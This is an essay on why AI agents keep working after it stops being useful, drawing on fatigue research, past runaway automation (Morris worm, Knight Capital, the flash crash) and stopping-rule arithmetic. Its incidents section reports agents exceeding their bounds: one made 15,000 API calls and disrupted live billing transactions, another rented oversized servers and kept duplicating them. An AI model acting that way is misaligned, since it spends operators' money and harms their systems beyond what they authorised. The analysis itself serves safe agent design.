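# When AI agents should stop working: lost friction, missing stopping signals and deliberate stopping rules

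## What tells people to stop, and what an AI agent lacks

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. People use agents to write software, look things up, answer messages and operate other programs, sometimes for hours without anyone watching. Somebody has to decide when that work ends. Human workers often stop without such a decision, because they get tired, run out of materials, go home or find something better to do. An agent doesn't get tired, and one more step may cost its operator (the person or firm that runs it) a fraction of a cent, so the work can continue after it stops being useful.

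### One job, done twice

Suppose a small firm asks an office worker to check the phone numbers of its 300 suppliers. The worker starts in the morning. Most suppliers list their number on a website, and these go quickly. By three in the afternoon about 20 are left, all firms that have changed their name, have no website, or may have closed. Each takes ten minutes to check, and half the time the worker finds nothing. The worker's eyes hurt, a colleague wants help with an invoice, and the office shuts at five. The worker writes "not found" next to the last 12 and hands in the list.

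Nobody told the worker to stop at 288. The worker stopped partly because of friction, which is any demand on effort, time, money or materials that slows work or discourages more of it, such as the ten dull minutes each supplier took. The sore eyes, the colleague and the clock were stopping signals, meaning information that it may be time to stop. A stopping rule is a stated condition under which work ends, such as "give up on a supplier after three searches". The firm never wrote a stopping rule and didn't notice that it lacked one.

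Now the firm gives the same list to an agent. A program sends the model the instruction, a description of the available tools (here a web search and the spreadsheet) and a record of everything so far. The model replies with text that either requests a tool or gives a final answer. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model. Each round of this loop is one step. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, when it reaches a cap that someone set beforehand, when a person interrupts, or when something breaks. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones, and providers usually charge by the token.

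The agent reaches the same 12 suppliers. It may well mark them "not found" and finish, as the worker did. Models can end a task on their own, and sometimes do so too early. But the agent may also try another spelling, then another directory, then go back over the 288 finished entries in case one has changed. No ache or boredom makes the 401st search harder to begin than the first. Inside this loop, the model can tell that the searching has become pointless only from its own reading of the record.

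### Two views of fatigue

What exactly the agent is missing depends on what fatigue is, and psychologists have not settled that.

On the older view, effort uses up a resource, fatigue is the state of having little of it left, and performance drops as a result. André, Audiffren and Baumeister (2019), in *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control*, compared this view with its main rival and found both inadequate. The resource view's problem is that nobody has identified the resource. Its defenders have proposed blood glucose and the glycogen stored in certain brain cells, but critics have disputed both. Baumeister is one of the view's best-known defenders, which makes the paper's criticism of it somewhat more credible.

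The rival view treats fatigue as the output of a cost-benefit calculation. Boksem and Tops proposed a biological version in 2008, which Massar, Csathó and Van der Linden summarise in *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* (2018). In this version, the brain constantly monitors the energy a task uses and weighs it against the value of what the task brings in, and a person puts in effort only while the goal seems important enough. In 2013, Kurzban and colleagues moved the emphasis from energy to opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the same mental capacity could be doing. *When do we experience effort?*, a philosophical paper from January 2026 that rejects cost-based accounts, quotes their definition of felt effort as "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs – especially the opportunity cost" of continuing. Even daydreaming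 counts as an alternative, since it is always available and immediately rewarding. On this view, if the reward for a task is fixed, the task becomes less worthwhile as the hours increase, and the person feels this as tiredness.

According to the resource view, the office worker had run low on the resource, whereas Kurzban's view is that the invoice had started to look like a better use of the afternoon.

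One way to tell the two apart is to raise the pay, which should revive someone who has lost interest but do little for someone whose supply has run out. In *A multifaceted investigation of the link between mental fatigue and task disengagement*, Hopstaken, van der Linden and colleagues (2015) had people spend two hours on the n-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant must say whether each matches the letter a set number of places earlier. Performance, pupil size and a brain response that researchers use as a sign of attention all fell, then went back up when the experimenters increased the rewards. This seems to support the cost-benefit view.

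Otto, Zijlstra and Goebel (2018), however, point out in *Feeling the force* that most of the evidence Kurzban and colleagues reviewed came from tasks of about 20 minutes, while people with jobs do mental work for hours. They cite an experiment by Gergelyfi and colleagues in which participants solved Sudoku puzzles for two hours. Performance got worse as fatigue built up, and a larger reward did not help. So two experiments of the same length gave opposite results, perhaps because the tasks or the sizes of the rewards differed.

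The opportunity-cost account also doesn't readily explain why harder versions of a task feel worse. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, note that people will give up money, and even accept physical pain, to avoid the hardest levels of the n-back task. Yet the next-best thing they could be doing, letting the mind wander, is worth the same whether they have to remember two letters back or three. A defender can answer that the harder version leaves less capacity free for mind-wandering, but this works only if opportunity cost is defined to suit the answer. The three reviewers consider the idea too loosely specified and judge that neuroscience still has no agreed account of where the cost of mental effort comes from.

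Some researchers now look for a middle position. André and colleagues accept that people weigh benefits against drawbacks, but add that controlling attention for a long time weakens connections within the brain network that produces the control. Wiehler and colleagues, in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control* (2022), propose that hard thinking leaves behind potentially toxic substances that the brain must recycle. They scanned people after demanding or easy work and found signs that glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, was building up in the group given demanding work. They found no such change in the visual cortex, which both groups had been using. In Scientific American's *Why Thinking Hard Wears You Out*, the neuroscientist Matthew Apps, who took no part in the work, called it exciting that accumulation might explain what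 researchers had long attributed to depletion.

The dispute matters to someone running an agent mainly because the two views suggest different substitutes for fatigue. If fatigue measures how much work has been done, a cap on steps or spending does a similar job. If it reflects a comparison with other uses of one's time, a cap replaces only part of it, because an agent with a single task has no other work to compare the next search with.

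### How willingness to work changes from minute to minute

Both views predict that the same offer of work will look worse to a tired person. *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* (Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2021) tested this prediction one choice at a time. Thirty-six people lay in a brain scanner holding a device that measured their grip. Each made 216 choices between five seconds of rest, for 1 credit, and five seconds of work, for 6, 8 or 10 credits. Work meant squeezing the device at 30, 39 or 48 per cent of the person's maximum grip for at least three of the five seconds. The credits counted towards a bonus of up to £10.

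Before the scan, the same people had made 75 similar choices but had to act on only a random tenth of them, by squeezing or resting, so they stayed fresh. In that state they accepted each combination of pay and effort later offered in the scanner at least 95 per cent of the time. In the scanner they had to act on every choice, with no scheduled breaks, and they turned down the same offers more and more often as the session went on. The more a person had already squeezed, the more the effort in a new offer put them off. They still succeeded on about 97 per cent of the squeezes they attempted, so they were turning down work well before their muscles failed.

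Müller and colleagues fitted a formula to these choices. The value of a work offer is

SV = R − (RF + UF) × k × E²

where R is the level of reward, E is the level of effort and k is a number for how much this particular person dislikes effort when fresh. The other two terms are fatigue. RF, recoverable fatigue, goes up after each bout of work in proportion to the effort and comes down with rest. UF, unrecoverable fatigue, goes up with work too, but the five-second rests do nothing to reduce it. Each starts at 0.5. Rest always has a value of 1, so the model predicts an even chance of working when SV equals 1 and a growing preference for rest below that.

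This example uses an invented k of 0.15. The formula uses level numbers instead of raw amounts, so 6 credits count as 4 and a 48 per cent squeeze also counts as 4. For a fresh person this offer, the worst in the set, is worth 4 − 1 × 0.15 × 16 = 1.6, which is more than rest is worth. Once total fatigue has risen from 1 to 1.5, the same offer is worth 0.4, which is less than rest. The best offer, 10 credits for a 30 per cent squeeze, is still worth 5.1. In this model, fatigue makes effort count more heavily against the reward, so people give up hard, badly paid work first and can continue easy, well-paid work for a long time.

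The full formula explained people's choices better than versions with one kind of fatigue or none. In a second experiment, 40 people could not choose whether to work, and rated their tiredness after each trial. Their ratings rose with effort, fell after rest and did not depend on the reward, and the version with both kinds of fatigue again fitted best. The task was squeezing a handle, and Müller and colleagues leave open whether mental effort, such as checking phone numbers, follows the same pattern. They also cannot fully exclude boredom or the passing of time as the source of the slow component.

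People do not seem to plan these breaks in advance either. *How the Brain Decides When to Work and When to Rest* reports experiments in which participants adjusted the length of an effort as they went along, keeping their accumulated sense of cost between fixed bounds, much as a thermostat does with temperature. This process is close to a stopping rule, though nobody had to write it.

### What happened when starting became easy

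Like fatigue, the effort of starting a task breaks up a working day. Starting takes some effort, so a person with ten minutes before a meeting often won't begin a new task. A study of one American technology company suggests what happens when that obstacle is removed.

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business, spent eight months in 2025 studying work at a firm of about 200 people, where employees had broad access to generative AI tools. Ye was regularly on site, sat in on meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews, in which people went through their workflows and described what had changed. Ye told Laura Counts, who interviewed her for the university, that the two researchers began without a hypothesis about whether AI would increase or reduce work.

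The researchers found that AI increased people's work in a few ways. People took on tasks that someone else would once have done, or that no one would have attempted. They kept several pieces of work going at once, and some ran multiple agents in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings. They also worked in what used to be gaps, sending a prompt (an instruction to the AI) over lunch, just before a meeting, or in the evening when an idea came up. According to Ye, this removed some of the "natural stopping points" in the day. People often did this extra work without being asked by a manager.

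They mostly enjoyed it in the moment, and told Ye about momentum and feeling capable of more. When asked about their work as a whole, some said they were busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. Ye worries about a ratchet, in which extra output raises everyone's expectations and people then have to produce more to meet them.

The study covers one firm, and Ye and Ranganathan were still doing the research when they first published their findings in *Harvard Business Review*. They observed employees and asked questions but did not assign AI tools to some and withhold them from others, so they cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of deadlines, ambition or whatever else was going on at the company in 2025. People who work in technology may also be unusually keen to try one more thing. The account is best read as a careful description of a mechanism, without an estimate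 of how common or large the effect is.

The mechanism is at least recognisable to others. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, the programmer Willison (2026) reported running two or three projects in parallel and feeling almost completely drained after an hour or two. Willison also knew people who were losing sleep because they could not resist "just one more prompt". All of them had bodies that could signal tiredness. Willison felt that signal early and strongly. The others presumably felt it too, and carried on because the next step was so small.

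That last point is the one that applies to agents, though the Berkeley study did not examine them as workers. When a step takes almost no effort to begin, people take fewer pauses even though they still get tired. An agent can begin a step just as easily, and it does not get tired. When an employee leaves an agent running through a meeting, the employee's lunch break and bedtime no longer interrupt the work.

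### Which limits survive

Tiredness is only one of the things that limit human work. The table lists the main limits, along with two that matter mostly for machines.

| Limit | How it stops or slows a person | What becomes of it with an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The body | Tiredness, hunger and sleep break off the work | Vanishes |
| Something better to do | Other tasks, or a daydream, grow more attractive | Vanishes, unless someone gives the agent other work to weigh against this |
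| Working hours | The office closes | Vanishes: the loop can run through nights and weekends |
| Materials | Paper, parts or ingredients run out | Shrinks for digital work, remains if the agent orders or uses physical goods |
| Wages | Someone pays for each hour and asks what it bought | Shrinks to a usage bill, but the bill remains |
| Colleagues' patience | People tire of the fifth question | Shrinks: the annoyance is still there, but may never reach the loop |
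| Computing capacity | Hardly arises | Remains: providers have finite machines and restrict how fast a customer can use them |
| Context length | People forget, and take notes | Remains: a model can take in only so many tokens at once |

An AI agent's total bill grows faster than its number of steps, because at each step the program sends the model the entire record, which keeps growing. Suppose the record starts at 5,000 tokens, each step adds 1,000, and the provider charges a hypothetical $1 per million tokens read. The first step costs half a cent, the hundredth costs about ten cents, and the first hundred together cost $5.45. A thousand steps cost about $504, more than ninety times as much as a hundred. Yet the last step costs only about a dollar, so an operator who looked at that step alone would see little reason to object.

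Real bills rise less steeply than this because many providers charge less for text that the model has already read, and many programs shorten the older parts of the record. The example also leaves out the tokens that the model writes, which usually cost more apiece. Still, costs commonly build up across steps without any single step standing out as expensive. Wages build up the same way, but a manager can see an employee at a desk on the third day of a one-day job, while an agent's bill may reach someone in another department at the end of the month.

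A limit on context length can prolong an agent's work rather than end it. In the thousand-step example, the record would pass a million tokens, which may be more than the model can take in. The loop might then fail, but more often the program replaces the older part of the record with a summary and continues. If the summary omits that a directory had no entry for a particular supplier, the agent may search that directory again.

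Capacity limits have a related weakness, because a provider that restricts requests per minute slows every customer's agents equally, whether or not their recent searches found anything. An agent can wait and then continue, while a person gets irritated and has time to wonder whether the job is worth it.

Colleagues' patience is the easiest of these to overlook. An office worker who phones a supplier for the third time and hears a sigh probably won't call again. An agent that sends a fourth email may get no reply, and so no sign that the recipient is losing patience. The recipient's lost time is an externality, a loss to someone other than the party deciding whether to continue, and the usage bill does not include it.

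### Fatigue is a poor guide

Fatigue is arguably a poor stopping signal even for people. It does not measure whether work is worth doing, and sometimes it barely measures how hard the work is. *Towards a domain-general mechanistic model of fatigue*, a paper from September 2026, describes an experiment in which 31 people with a traumatic brain injury and 17 healthy people did four blocks of a fairly hard memory task and four of a trivial one that amounted to recognising letters. They reported about as much fatigue from the trivial task as from the hard one. The sample was small and most participants had an injury that often causes fatigue, but the researchers had expected a difference and did not find one.

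Tired people also turn down good opportunities. Steward and Chib, in *The Neurobiology of Cognitive Fatigue and Its Influence on Effort-Based Choice*, had participants choose between levels of effort and reward before and after tiring mental work. Afterwards, they were more likely to pass up larger rewards that took more effort. It is hard to tell from the choices alone whether this was a mistake, since the effort may really have been harder for them by then. An employer who wanted the harder task done would still have been worse off.

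People may also keep going but do the work worse. Massar and colleagues describe experiments by Shingledecker and Holding in which participants had to find a fault in an electrical circuit. They could check several circuits, which was laborious but usually succeeded, or check just one and hope. Tired participants took the gamble more often than rested ones. Something similar may have happened with the office worker's last 12 suppliers, where perhaps four of the numbers could have been found.

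The signal to stop can also come too early for some people and be too weak for others, who override it. *Limit values for the web instrument Need for Recovery based on health*, a study of working conditions, describes employees who decide to continue despite being tired. Resisting the need to rest takes self-control, which draws on mental capacity that fatigue has already reduced, and these employees then find it harder to switch off in the evening.

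These objections are fair, and they rule out treating fatigue as a model of good judgement. But a signal can be a bad measure and still be useful as an interruption. Sore eyes make the worker look up, which gives them a chance to notice information that the fatigue itself doesn't provide, such as the time, the colleague with the invoice, or the fact that the last hour produced one phone number.

Fatigue also sets in whatever the worker believes. A clerk who is sure that the next directory will have the number still gets tired. In the agent's loop, the model that chose the last 400 searches also judges whether to make another, based on a record made up largely of its own earlier choices. If it is wrong about the prospects, nothing else in the basic loop prompts it to stop, whereas the clerk has fatigue as a second, very crude check. How often models misjudge this in practice is a separate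 question, and a capable model may judge better than a tired clerk.

Steady attention is much of the reason to use agents, because the 300th supplier can get the same care as the first, with no fatigue tempting anyone to cut the checks short. Agents don't need to get tired, but they do need something to replace the interruptions that tiredness causes. Ye already advises employers to build interruptions into people's work, through short, structured pauses before major decisions, in which someone has to offer a counterargument or connect the choice to the organisation's goals, and through set times for dealing with AI output instead of reacting to each piece as it appears. Employees can at least feel that they need such a pause, but with an agent, someone has to build it into the program around the model or be there to stop the work.

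## How automated systems have run on unchecked

Unattended programs repeated themselves long before AI agents existed, and courts, regulators or bystanders recorded what happened when the damage was large or strange enough. We can ask four questions about each case: what would have stopped a person doing the same work by hand, what stopping signal existed, why it had no effect, and what finally ended the run.

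### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. Morris wanted it to spread widely without being noticed and needed only one copy on each computer, so the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy before copying itself there. According to the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, this check went wrong because of an exception Morris had added. He feared that administrators would protect their computers by making them falsely report that they already had a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer.

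Morris probably thought it was safe to let one in seven duplicate copies of his worm keep running. Shutting down a computer killed the copies on it, and people typically did that every week or two, so he expected few extras to build up. The buildup depends on how often each copy reaches a machine that already has one. If this happens N times before the copy's own computer is shut down, the copy leaves N/7 extras behind on average. The extras die out if N is 3, but if N is 70, each copy leaves ten more, and each of those can leave another ten. Morris had greatly underestimated N, and computers around the United States slowed severely or crashed.

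Someone installing the worm by hand would have seen that a machine already had a copy and moved on, or at least noticed that the machine was barely responding. The worm did detect existing copies, but it was designed to ignore them one time in seven, and it never checked how overloaded the machine was. Morris had also built in no way to recall the copies. When he realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Administrators ended the outbreak over the following days by disconnecting machines, analysing the worm and sharing fixes. The court put the cost of dealing with it at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site.

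Morris wrote a stopping rule and then added an exception to it. The exception had a sensible purpose, but nobody had tested how it would behave with thousands of copies of the program running. Agents that can start other agents pose the same problem.

### The $23 million book

The next case did almost no harm, and its arithmetic is easy to follow. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) described how a postdoc tried to buy his laboratory another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

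Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Starting from a bordeebook price of $100, profnath would go to $99.83, bordeebook to $126.84, profnath to $126.63 and bordeebook to $160.89. A full round multiplies the price by

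0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

so both prices rise by about 27 per cent a day and double roughly every three days. At the end of Eisen's second day of watching, the dearer copy cost $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds multiply that by 6.7, which gives the peak of $23,698,655.93 almost to the dollar.

Each multiplier makes sense by itself. profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its excellent ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy the book elsewhere, so it needed a margin. Prices rise whenever the product of the two multipliers is above 1. Because profnath undercut by only 0.17 per cent, nearly any margin at bordeebook was enough to push prices up for ever. To hold them level against bordeebook's margin, profnath would have had to undercut by about 21 per cent.

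A bookseller pricing by hand would have stopped raising the price long before it reached a million dollars, because nobody was buying and used copies were on sale for the price of a meal. Both facts were on the same web page, but neither program used them. Each program used only the other seller's price, which always led it to change its own again. In Eisen's words, the algorithms lacked "a built-in sanity check".

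A person ended the price spiral, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath with noticing it on 18 April, at the peak. The next day profnath's price was $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. That is 1.2706 times as much, so bordeebook's rule was evidently still running unchanged. Correcting the price had not necessarily removed the cause of the spiral. If profnath had also gone back to its old rule, the price would have passed $23 million again in about 51 days.

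### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a similar lack of checks cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, described the sequence of events in an October 2013 order.

Knight filled customers' orders with a program called a router, which split each order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A counter tracked how many shares had been traded so that the router would stop once it had filled the order. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but left its code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, which disconnected the counter from Power Peg, and didn't retest Power Peg. The fault had no effect for seven years because nobody switched Power Peg on.

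In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, orders of the same kind switched on Power Peg, which kept sending out small orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares.

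A human trader with an order for 500 shares stops at 500. One part of Knight's order-handling software also detected that its orders were full, but it didn't pass this on to the router. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The unmatched trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected this limit to anything that could block further orders.

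The staff then had to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which switched on Power Peg there as well and made things worse. By the time they stopped it, Knight had lost roughly $10 million for every minute of trading. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

The technician's mistake was only one cause of what happened. People forget to copy files fairly often, and the mistake would have cost little money if the counter had still worked, if someone had read the emails, or if the account limit had been able to block an order.

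### Five seconds in May 2010

Knight's account limit could not stop its trading, but a deliberate stop had worked in another American market two years earlier. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their joint findings that September.

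At 2:32 in the afternoon a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The investor's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume was a poor guide because high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

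The same investor had made a sale of similar size before, partly by hand and partly with programs that did consider price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent, and offers to buy almost disappeared. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which triggers when the next trades would move the price too far, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers came forward. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

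The investor's program kept selling until about 2:51, even as the market rose. The pause only stopped everyone from trading for long enough that people and other programs could adjust. It did not correct the investor's program or switch it off, and it didn't depend on identifying which participant was at fault.

One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since prices might have turned then anyway, and researchers and prosecutors have since argued about what started the fall. But the timing fits, and the trading in individual shares gives some support. Those shares had no common pause of this kind, and many kept falling after the E-Mini had turned. By three o'clock, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities had taken place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level, some at a cent or less. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

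The same report contains evidence that stopping can do harm. Many trading firms' software paused after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. These pauses protected the firms that used them, but when many set in at about the same time, buyers for individual shares disappeared just when sellers needed them. Regulators responded that June with a rule that stopped trading in a share everywhere for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

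### An agent and a missing value

None of these older programs could be expected to recognize that its work had become pointless. The worm and the pricing rules had no model of their purpose. An AI agent can in principle read its own record, notice that it is making no progress and say so. In three incidents from 2026, agents or the people using them still kept going.

The most expensive case involved an agent that a global financial-services company had set up to sort out discrepancies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value, an entry with nothing usable in it, and the formatting tool it called to deal with the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another, making more than 15,000 API calls (paid requests to another program's service) in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*,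 attributes this account to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security business. Pogorelec (2026) gives the same cost in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

That comes to a little over $3 a call, at more than four calls a second. Models usually need at least a few seconds for an expensive request, so many of these calls probably ran at the same time. No attacker was involved. The agent could write to the company's billing databases as well as read them, and its attempts disrupted live transactions. The $50,000 does not include the damage from that disruption.

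A bookkeeper who can't make sense of an entry might try twice and then ask a colleague. The agent got much the same signal when its tool failed, but in an agent's loop an error message is just another result added to the record, and the model may respond by stopping or by trying something else. Trying something else is often right, because many errors are temporary or can be worked around. Here no correction worked, and nothing outside the model counted the attempts. Churchill writes that the agent was eventually caught but doesn't say who or what caught it, so the fourth question has no good answer in this case.

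Churchill's firm runs its own agents unattended and advertises the limits it places on them, so the lesson drawn from this incident calls for some caution. Even so, the main conclusion holds up. The run was so fast that a spending report would have arrived after the money was spent.

### A network scan and its servers

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account of the network-scan case by a member of DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise the technology that connects the Internet's large networks. On 9 May an agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. It said that its instructions barred it from writing code in their repositories, and that its user had set a deadline for the following week, when its key to Amazon's cloud service would expire. The administrators told it to read the registration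 guide, and then to get permission from its owner.

The agent rented computers for the scan. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) lists five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus extra equipment to spread the load and take over if something failed. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The agent also repeatedly ran its template, the file that describes what to rent, and each run set up another copy of everything. The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30, which Amazon later reduced to $1,894.

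This case combines two failures. An agent that rented five huge servers for a hobby network and then stopped would still have overpaid. This agent also ran the template repeatedly, in a loop where each step looked like the one before and only the number of repetitions was wrong. A limit on the size of each purchase would catch the oversized servers but might let through a hundred small duplicates, which a check for repetition would catch, though that check would miss the servers. InfoQ doesn't report how much each failure added to the bill. Outsiders may also have caused some of the cost, since Lan Tian describes attempts to waste the agent's cloud traffic and trap it in endless tasks.

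Unlike the accounting agent, an agent that rents servers can keep costing money after it stops, because the servers are billed until someone turns them off.

A person renting the same equipment would have seen an hourly price and probably hesitated. The agent also had access to prices, and it had a list of what it had already set up, but it seems not to have weighed either against its goal of a fast, reliable scan. The deadline, the only limit the operator had mentioned, was days away. According to InfoQ, a credit card charge alerted the operator. Amazon's budget alerts rely on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. Its activity log records the creation of a server within minutes and could have been used for a timely warning, but nobody had arranged to receive one.

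Slow billing is also a problem when no agent has kept running. Alongside the scan, InfoQ describes a three-person agency that usually paid $10 to $15 a month, then was charged $14,000 in one day after thieves used its access keys to run AI models. Its owners also found out from their card.

The operator of the scanning agent concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". With the same access, a more capable model could have spent just as much, though it might well have chosen smaller servers or noticed the duplicates.

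### The wallet that refilled itself

The smallest of the three incidents is the closest to everyday work. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, spent a weekend writing code with Anthropic's model Claude, partly from a phone. Jenkins told Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*) that the prepaid balance for this work was set to refill by charging $1,000 to a card whenever it ran out. At dinner, Jenkins glanced at a usage dashboard and saw that the weekend had cost $1,000.

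An empty wallet is a clear stopping signal because work halts and someone has to decide whether to add money. With automatic refilling, nobody had to make that decision, and the charge appeared on a card statement. Many of Maxio's employees need approval to exceed their spending limits, but Jenkins had no limit.

Jenkins was present for much of this episode and kept approving suggestions, so the agent was not simply running on alone. Jenkins describes "just chatting" until the project had drifted somewhere nobody wanted, and also blames the agent's mistakes, which cost money to make and more to fix. Some of the $1,000 presumably bought useful code. The episode therefore resembles the Berkeley researchers' account of people who keep sending one more prompt, except that here a convenience setting had removed an existing limit. Jenkins found out by chance, from looking at a phone. Afterwards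 Jenkins moved simpler tasks to cheaper models and began using tools that shorten the models' replies. These changes make each step cheaper but don't set a point at which the work should end.

### Warning signs

The clearest sign of trouble in these cases is that the system keeps repeating a step that should bring the work closer to its end but doesn't. Knight's router kept buying for customers whose orders were full, and the accounting agent kept correcting an entry that stayed broken. Repetition alone is not enough to go on, since a program that checks for new mail every minute is meant to repeat itself.

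In a different pattern, a system's output returns as its input, slightly larger each time. This happened with the two sellers' prices, the trading volume on 6 May and the worm's copies. Such systems can seem to work normally for a long time because every step is small and follows the rules. To detect the growth, one has to multiply the changes over a full round, as with the two sellers, and check whether the result is above 1.

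In several cases, someone had earlier weakened or removed a limit for a good reason. Morris wanted to defeat false answers, Knight's programmers were reorganising their code, and Jenkins didn't want to be interrupted by an empty balance. Such changes rarely cause trouble immediately, so nobody connects them with stopping. Before automating a refill, a retry or an approval, an operator could check what else the manual step prevents.

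Then there is the question of where the signal goes. Emails that nobody reads, an account limit connected to nothing and a bill that arrives the next day all contain the right information, and none of them can stop the work. How much this matters depends on speed:

loss = rate of loss × (time until someone notices + time needed to stop)

The accounting agent was spending about $50,000 an hour. At that rate, relying on billing data that was 24 hours old would have cost the company $1.2 million. Slower spending can cause a larger loss if it goes unnoticed for longer. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on Claude for a failed coding project over nearly five months before anyone noticed. That averages about $500 an hour, a hundredth of the accounting agent's rate, but the total was 36 times as high.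 Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so only an automatic stop would have kept its loss small. Even if an employee had noticed at once, taking three minutes to find the right switch would have let the loss reach $30 million.

All of these signs are easier to see afterwards. Knight's staff had presumably ignored similar emails on many mornings when nothing went wrong, and plenty of people have a card that refills a balance without ever regretting it. These cases were chosen because they went wrong or, for the futures pause, because a stop seems to have worked, so they can't show how often automated systems run on. Calculating a failure rate would require counting all the runs, including those that finished properly and those that wasted $40 without anyone noticing. Surveys of agent software for loops without limits measure only how many programs could run on if something went wrong. Eisen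 thought it impossible that the laboratory had stumbled on the only price spiral of its kind. He was probably right, but nobody knows how many others there were.

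## Calculating when further work is not worth its cost

Each of those runs had a step after which continuing was a mistake. That step is easy to find in hindsight, but finding it in advance takes a rule. The usual rule is to continue as long as the expected gain from the next step (the average over everything that might happen) exceeds the step's cost. If one more search has a 10 per cent chance of finding a supplier's phone number worth $2 to the firm, the expected gain is 20 cents. The search is worth making if it costs a cent, but not if it costs a dollar.

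This calculation should exclude resources the agent has already used. An agent that has made 400 fruitless searches can't recover the resources they used, whether or not it searches again. But the failures are still relevant as evidence, because they suggest that the next search will fail too.

### Cheap tries and expensive readers

Suppose an agent writes versions of an advertisement. Each version's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each version costs c to produce, in the same units. The agent learns each version's value as soon as it has written it, and can use the best one at the end.

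Call the best value so far z. Another try helps only if it beats z, which happens with probability 1 − z. When it does, the improvement is on average half the remaining distance to 1, or (1 − z)/2. The expected gain from another try is therefore

(1 − z) × (1 − z)/2 = (1 − z)²/2

The agent should stop once this has fallen to c, which gives the threshold

z = 1 − √(2c)

Any single try reaches the threshold with probability 1 − z, or √(2c), so the search takes 1/√(2c) tries on average.

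*Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter on stopping problems hosted by UCLA's mathematics department, derives the same threshold for a house seller who pays c for each offer. The threshold is the same whether or not the seller can go back to an earlier offer. An offer that was too low to accept when it arrived is still too low later, because the seller's prospects haven't changed.

| Cost per try | Threshold | Average number of tries | Average total cost | Average value of the result |
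| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

When the cost per try falls by a factor of 100, the number of tries rises by only a factor of 10. The operator therefore gets a better advertisement for less money and has no reason to object to 500 versions, even though going from 50 tries to 500 raises the average value of the result by less than 0.01.

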